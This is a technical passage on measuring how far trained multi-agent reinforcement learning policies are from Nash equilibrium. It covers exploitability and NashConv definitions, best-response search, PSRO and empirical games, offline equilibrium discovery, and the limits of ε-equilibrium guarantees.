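One way to obtain consistent beliefs is to mix a little random play into every policy and record which hidden histories occur at each information set. The gain must then be measured conditional on reaching that information set, because the gain from the start of the episode is close to zero when play rarely gets there, as in the entry game. With 1% forced entry, the incumbent would face about 100 entries in 10,000 episodes. A history that requires two 1% trembles would occur about once, so testing it requires resetting episodes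 to that history.

Testing a finite set of tremble sizes proves nothing about the limit in the definition of sequential equilibrium. It can support a narrower claim, for example that with 1% random play, the search found no conditional gain above a stated number at any information set tested. For a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium, the researcher also has to show that the common belief does not depend on the agents' policies, which is a property of the environment, not of the training run.

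## Measuring how far a trained joint policy is from equilibrium

Trained joint policies are almost never exact equilibria. Networks only approximate the best policy, and many algorithms stabilise training with a bonus for random play, which also pushes policies away from equilibrium. Researchers therefore report how much the agents could gain by deviating, usually as a single number called exploitability or NashConv. Papers define this number differently, and a weak search for deviations underestimates it.

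### From deviation gains to one number

Write $\delta_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s deviation gain:

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi).$$

Researchers combine the gains of $n$ agents by taking the largest, the sum or the average:

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \max_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{Expl}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i(\pi).$$

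The largest gain is the smallest ε for which π is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, use the sum to measure the distance from equilibrium. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, use the average and call it exploitability. No gain is negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy. All three numbers are therefore zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and

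$$\text{Expl}(\pi) \le \varepsilon(\pi) \le \text{NashConv}(\pi) = n\,\text{Expl}(\pi).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the three numbers differ when one player could gain and the other could not:

| Joint policy | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | ε | NashConv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 always rock, player 2 uniform | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
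| Both always rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the profile's own return cancels from the sum. If $U$ is player 1's return,

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} U(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} U(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

Rudolph and colleagues halve this difference and call the result exploitability. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, use the same name for the whole difference, and Lockhart and colleagues use it for a single player's gain. An exploitability of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another may therefore describe the same policies.

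### Measuring the gains

A measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the policy class of the deviator, with at least as much memory as the claim covers.
2. Freeze the other agents' policies as they will run in deployment.
3. For each seat, compute a best response or train one.
4. Estimate the returns with and without the deviation on new episodes, with confidence intervals.
5. Report the gain for each seat next to the range of possible returns.

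Freezing the policies means keeping their action probabilities fixed. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026), which tests bidding agents in simulated electricity markets, turns off the other agents' exploration noise. That is correct for noise used only for training, but a policy's own randomness is part of its strategy. If a researcher replaces a nearly uniform rock-paper-scissors network with its most probable action, the measured gain from deviating rises from almost 0 to 1.

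If the game tree is small enough, a program can find an exact best response. It works back from the end of the game and picks the best action at each of the deviator's histories, weighting the hidden positions by how likely chance and the frozen policies make them. In larger games, researchers train the deviator, which is the single-agent problem described earlier. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three deviators for one agent, two with different policy-gradient algorithms and one that looks a single step ahead, and keeps the highest return. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studies an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains a separate deviator for each position at the table.

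Keeping the best of several deviators introduces a bias. Suppose ten deviators all have a true gain of zero, and the researcher measures each gain with a standard error of 0.1. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 on average. Running the winner again on fresh episodes removes the bias.

The estimates also need many episodes. The rescuers' returns had a standard deviation of 9.6 per episode. If the returns under a deviation have a similar spread, estimating each of the two returns from 10,000 episodes gives the gain to within about 0.27, at 95% confidence. Narrowing this to 0.05 takes about 280,000 episodes for each return. Poker results are even noisier. After a million hands against the program Slumbot, Fan and Farina's agent was ahead by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a reported uncertainty of 19 thousandths.

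No finite sample can show that a player's gain from deviating is exactly zero. Gauthier and colleagues, who monitor play in repeated one-shot games, therefore test against a margin η, the smallest gain the test should detect. With two players, three actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, their bound on the expected time to detect a gain is about 10,700 rounds for η = 0.1 and 1.3 million for η = 0.01.

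### A failed search does not certify an equilibrium

Let $\hat\pi_i$ be the best deviation that the search found. By the definition of the maximum,

$$U_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi) \le \delta_i(\pi).$$

Apart from sampling error, the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain, so a large measured gain refutes an equilibrium claim even if the search was crude. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, new agents trained against frozen policies won 91% to 96% of games against policies from independent learning and 94% against policies from league training, which uses a population of opponents. The survey concludes that none of its methods had come close to a Nash equilibrium.

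A small measured gain is much weaker evidence. The player in the left-right game could gain 1, but a gradient search that starts from its current policy finds nothing. A negative gain beyond sampling error does show that the search failed, because a true best response can't do worse than the current policy. Starting the deviator from the current policy usually prevents negative gains, but it doesn't help a search that is stuck there.

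*Mean-Field Diffuser* and *Beyond Reasoning* both describe their estimates as lower bounds. The electricity-market paper goes further and treats a sufficiently small estimate as evidence of an approximate ε-Nash equilibrium. That inference requires an upper bound on how much gain the search missed. If the deviator's return is known to be within η of the best possible return, the true gain is at most the measured gain plus η. Such a bound can come from an exact computation or from the rules of the game, as with Hanabi's maximum score of 25.

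Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. If a deviator gains 0.3 against one method's policies and 0.1 against another's, the second method's policies may be closer to equilibrium, or they may only be harder for that deviator to exploit.

### Exact exploitability in five larger games

Few public programs could compute exact exploitability for large games, so most papers on deep reinforcement learning reported it only for small ones such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states (histories a player can distinguish). For larger games, these papers mostly relied on trained deviators or on matches between agents. Rudolph and colleagues argue that small games test the wrong skill, because an agent in Leduc needs precise probabilities for a few situations it meets repeatedly, while an agent in a large game needs to play well in many situations it has never met.

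Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns raising a claim about all four. The other four are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on 3×3 boards where players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another in the classical version but loses the turn in the abrupt version.

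The software converts the two policies to sequence form and computes the expected payoff of every sequence against the other player's policy. It then picks the best action at each information state, working backwards. One computation takes under two minutes on an ordinary machine. The standard library, OpenSpiel, ran out of memory on all five games.

The study compared seven methods:

- PPO, PPG and MMD are generic policy-gradient methods. Each update raises the expected return, rewards randomness and limits the size of the step.
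- R-NaD is a less standard policy-gradient method, which changes the rewards to pull each policy towards a reference policy.
- NFSP is Heinrich and Silver's neural version of fictitious play.
- PSRO trains a growing population of policies.
- ESCHER is a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation.

Rudolph and colleagues tested 50 hyperparameter configurations per method, 350 in total. They ran each configuration on every game with three seeds, for 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best configurations for each method and game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. The new seeds serve the same purpose as fresh episodes for a winning deviator. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study used more than 345,000 CPU hours.

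The generic policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER and PSRO were mostly much worse. The paper plots these comparisons, and its tables give exploitability figures for PSRO and for tabular solvers, which store a separate strategy for every information state.

| Game | Value for player 1 | Discounted CFR, 512 iterations | Fictitious play, 512 iterations | PSRO, median configuration | PSRO, best tenth of configurations |
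|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 1 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 1 | at most 0.72 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.384 | 0.0010 | 0.193 | 1 | at most 0.75 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.667 | 0.0004 | 0.102 | 0.99 | at most 0.79 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.550 | 0.0004 | 0.287 | 0.99 | at most 0.80 |

Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the worst possible exploitability is 1. The appendix on the solvers omits the factor ½ from the formula, so the solver columns may be on a scale twice as large as the PSRO columns. Liar's Dice does not appear in these tables.

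The winning methods are still far from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code and found an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. Even allowing for the factor of two, these values are roughly a hundred or more times the discounted CFR figure. A tabular solver is the better choice for any game small enough for it, and the comparison of deep methods matters for larger games.

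Matches between the agents gave a similar ranking. The three generic methods were within 0.03 of one another in every game, and they beat NFSP by 0.08 to 0.30 per game, ESCHER by 0.18 to 0.52 and PSRO by 0.27 to 0.49. An early version of the paper also reports that the generic methods generally scored more against PSRO than an approximate Nash policy did. An equilibrium policy limits what any opponent can win, but it isn't designed to win as much as possible from a weak one. A score against a particular opponent is therefore a poor measure of distance from equilibrium.

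The study also suggests why earlier papers found PPO weak in such games. The entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the bonus for randomness, worked best between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Using those defaults would have made PPO look much worse than it is.

Rudolph and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have proved that generic policy gradients are as good as the alternatives. Four of their five games are similar to one another, they tested only one method from each rival family, and all methods were probably still improving at 10 million steps. PSRO and fictitious play have dozens of variants that the study did not test.

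### Work since that comparison

Fan and Farina build on the result by examining how PPO evaluates actions. PPO uses what happened later in the sampled episode, including the agents' random choices, which add noise. In single-agent training this noise fades as the policy becomes deterministic, but an equilibrium policy often has to stay random, so the noise remains even if the value estimates are perfect. Their algorithm, VRPO, learns a value for every action and averages over the later choices. On three of the five games, its exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG, which had already improved on the earlier study's results. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on Rudolph and colleagues' PPO variant, which pulls policies towards uniform play.

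Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play reaches a regularised Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a game with an added term that rewards randomness. They prove *best-iterate* convergence, which means that at least one policy in the run comes close to this equilibrium, but the researcher still has to find out which. In *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) prove convergence from any starting point. Fan and Farina note that no general convergence theorem covers PPO with neural networks.

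*NashDreamer* notes that, with the added term, MMD is guaranteed to reach only a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every agent responds to the others with some noise. Its exploitability therefore stays above zero however long it trains, unless the researcher gradually removes the term.

### Empirical games

A researcher with a collection of trained policies can treat each policy as a row or column and fill in the cells by playing them against each other. The result is an *empirical game*. PSRO builds one in a loop:

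1. Start with one policy per player.
2. Estimate the payoff of every combination of policies by simulation.
3. Solve this table, for example for a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each player against the other players' mixtures in that solution.
5. Add the new policies to the table and return to step 2.

Its predecessor, the double oracle algorithm of 2003, does the same with exact best responses.

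The solution is an equilibrium only among the listed policies. Suppose that the list for rock-paper-scissors contains only Rock and Paper:

| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium of this table is for both players to play Paper, and its deviation gain within the table is zero. In the full game, either player could gain 1 by switching to Scissors. If PSRO's training step finds Scissors, the table grows to three policies and its equilibrium becomes the uniform mixture. If the step fails, PSRO stops at Paper, and nothing in the table shows that a policy is missing.

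The gain in an empirical game is also a lower bound, because the search covers only the listed policies. Sampling error makes it less reliable. Rudolph and colleagues' PSRO code plays 1,000 games per cell by default, so with payoffs between −1 and 1, a cell has a standard error of up to about 0.03. With forty policies per player, there are 1,600 cells, which require 1.6 million games.

### Looking for equilibria in recorded data

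Sometimes the researcher has no simulator, only a fixed set of recorded episodes. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such data generally isn't enough even to verify a proposed equilibrium, because it would have to cover the joint policy and every unilateral deviation from that policy.

Suppose a log contains only rounds in which both players chose Paper. A researcher cannot tell from it what Scissors would have earned. Single-agent learning from recorded data usually relies on pessimism, the assumption that untried actions earn low rewards. In an equilibrium test, pessimism about deviations hides the profitable ones that the test is meant to find. If the researcher assumes that Scissors earns a low reward, both players choosing Paper looks like an equilibrium.

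Nguyen and Wellman's method, COffeE-PSRO, trains several neural networks to predict how the game works and runs PSRO on the predicted game. Where the networks' reward predictions differ, the data are probably thin, so the method penalizes each new policy for entering those regions. In some training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the new policy is rewarded only for avoiding those regions. This favours policies for which the data cover the opponent's deviations well. When the method chooses a mixture, it uses the highest prediction of a deviation's payoff and the lowest prediction of the mixture's own payoff, so uncertainty about a deviation raises the estimated gain from deviating.

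The method was tested on a two-player bargaining game with hidden valuations, using 500 to 2,000 recorded episodes of either random or equilibrium play. Its solutions tended to have smaller true deviation gains than those of the other offline methods. It chooses the candidate most likely to be close to equilibrium but does not certify that the candidate is close.

### What a small epsilon leaves open

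Even an exact ε says little about how close the profile is to an equilibrium in other respects. The textbook by Albrecht and colleagues gives this example:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

At (B, D), the row player would lose 1 by switching to A, and the column player would gain 1 by switching to C. The profile is therefore a 1-Nash equilibrium, and each player's payoff is 1. C is better than D for the column player whatever the row player does, and A is the row player's best reply to C, so the only Nash equilibrium is (A, C), where each player's payoff is 100.

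Here ε is 1, or 1% of the payoff range, yet each player gets only 1% of the equilibrium payoff. ε measures what one player can gain by deviating alone, but that deviation can open up a much larger gain for the other player. Once the column player has switched to C for a gain of 1, the row player can gain 99 by switching to A.

An ε is also an average over episodes. In a card game, a flaw that lets an opponent win an extra 50 in one deal out of 1,000 adds only 0.05 to the deviation gain. Someone who will play that deal for high stakes needs to know the gain conditional on the deal, which requires the tests that start from chosen histories, described in the previous section.

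### When low exploitability is a guarantee

In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, exploitability does limit the damage that any opponent can do. Let $v$ be the value of the game for player 1. Let $g_1 = \min_{\pi_2'} U(\pi_1, \pi_2')$ be the return that player 1's policy guarantees, and $g_2 = \max_{\pi_1'} U(\pi_1', \pi_2)$ the most that player 2's policy concedes. Then $g_1 \le v \le g_2$, and

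$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = (v - g_1) + (g_2 - v).$$

Against any opponent, each policy's expected return is therefore at most NashConv below the value of the game for its player. An agent that plays each seat half the time has a worst-case average return of $(g_1 - g_2)/2$, which is the negative of its exploitability when exploitability is defined as NashConv/2. If a win returns 1, a loss returns −1 and there are no draws, such an agent with an exploitability of 0.1 wins at least 45% of its games on average against any opponent.

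The guarantee does not hold outside this class of games. In Chicken, the profile in which driver 1 stays on course and driver 2 swerves is an exact equilibrium with zero exploitability, and driver 1 earns 7. If driver 2 also stays on course, driver 1 earns 0. Driver 2 earns 2 less by staying, so the Nash condition doesn't rule out driver 2 doing so by mistake or as a threat.

In a three-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee a player its equilibrium payoff if the other two change their strategies. Suppose that each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. All three picking heads is an exact equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses 2. But if two players switch to tails together, the third, still picking heads, loses 2.

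The card game Dou Dizhu, in which one landlord plays against two peasants, has this structure. Fan and Farina's agent beat the previous best program by an average of 0.152 per game over 100,000 deals that both programs played. The game has at least $10^{53}$ information sets, so nobody can compute the agent's exploitability. Even zero exploitability would not limit how much a landlord could lose to two peasants who change their play together.
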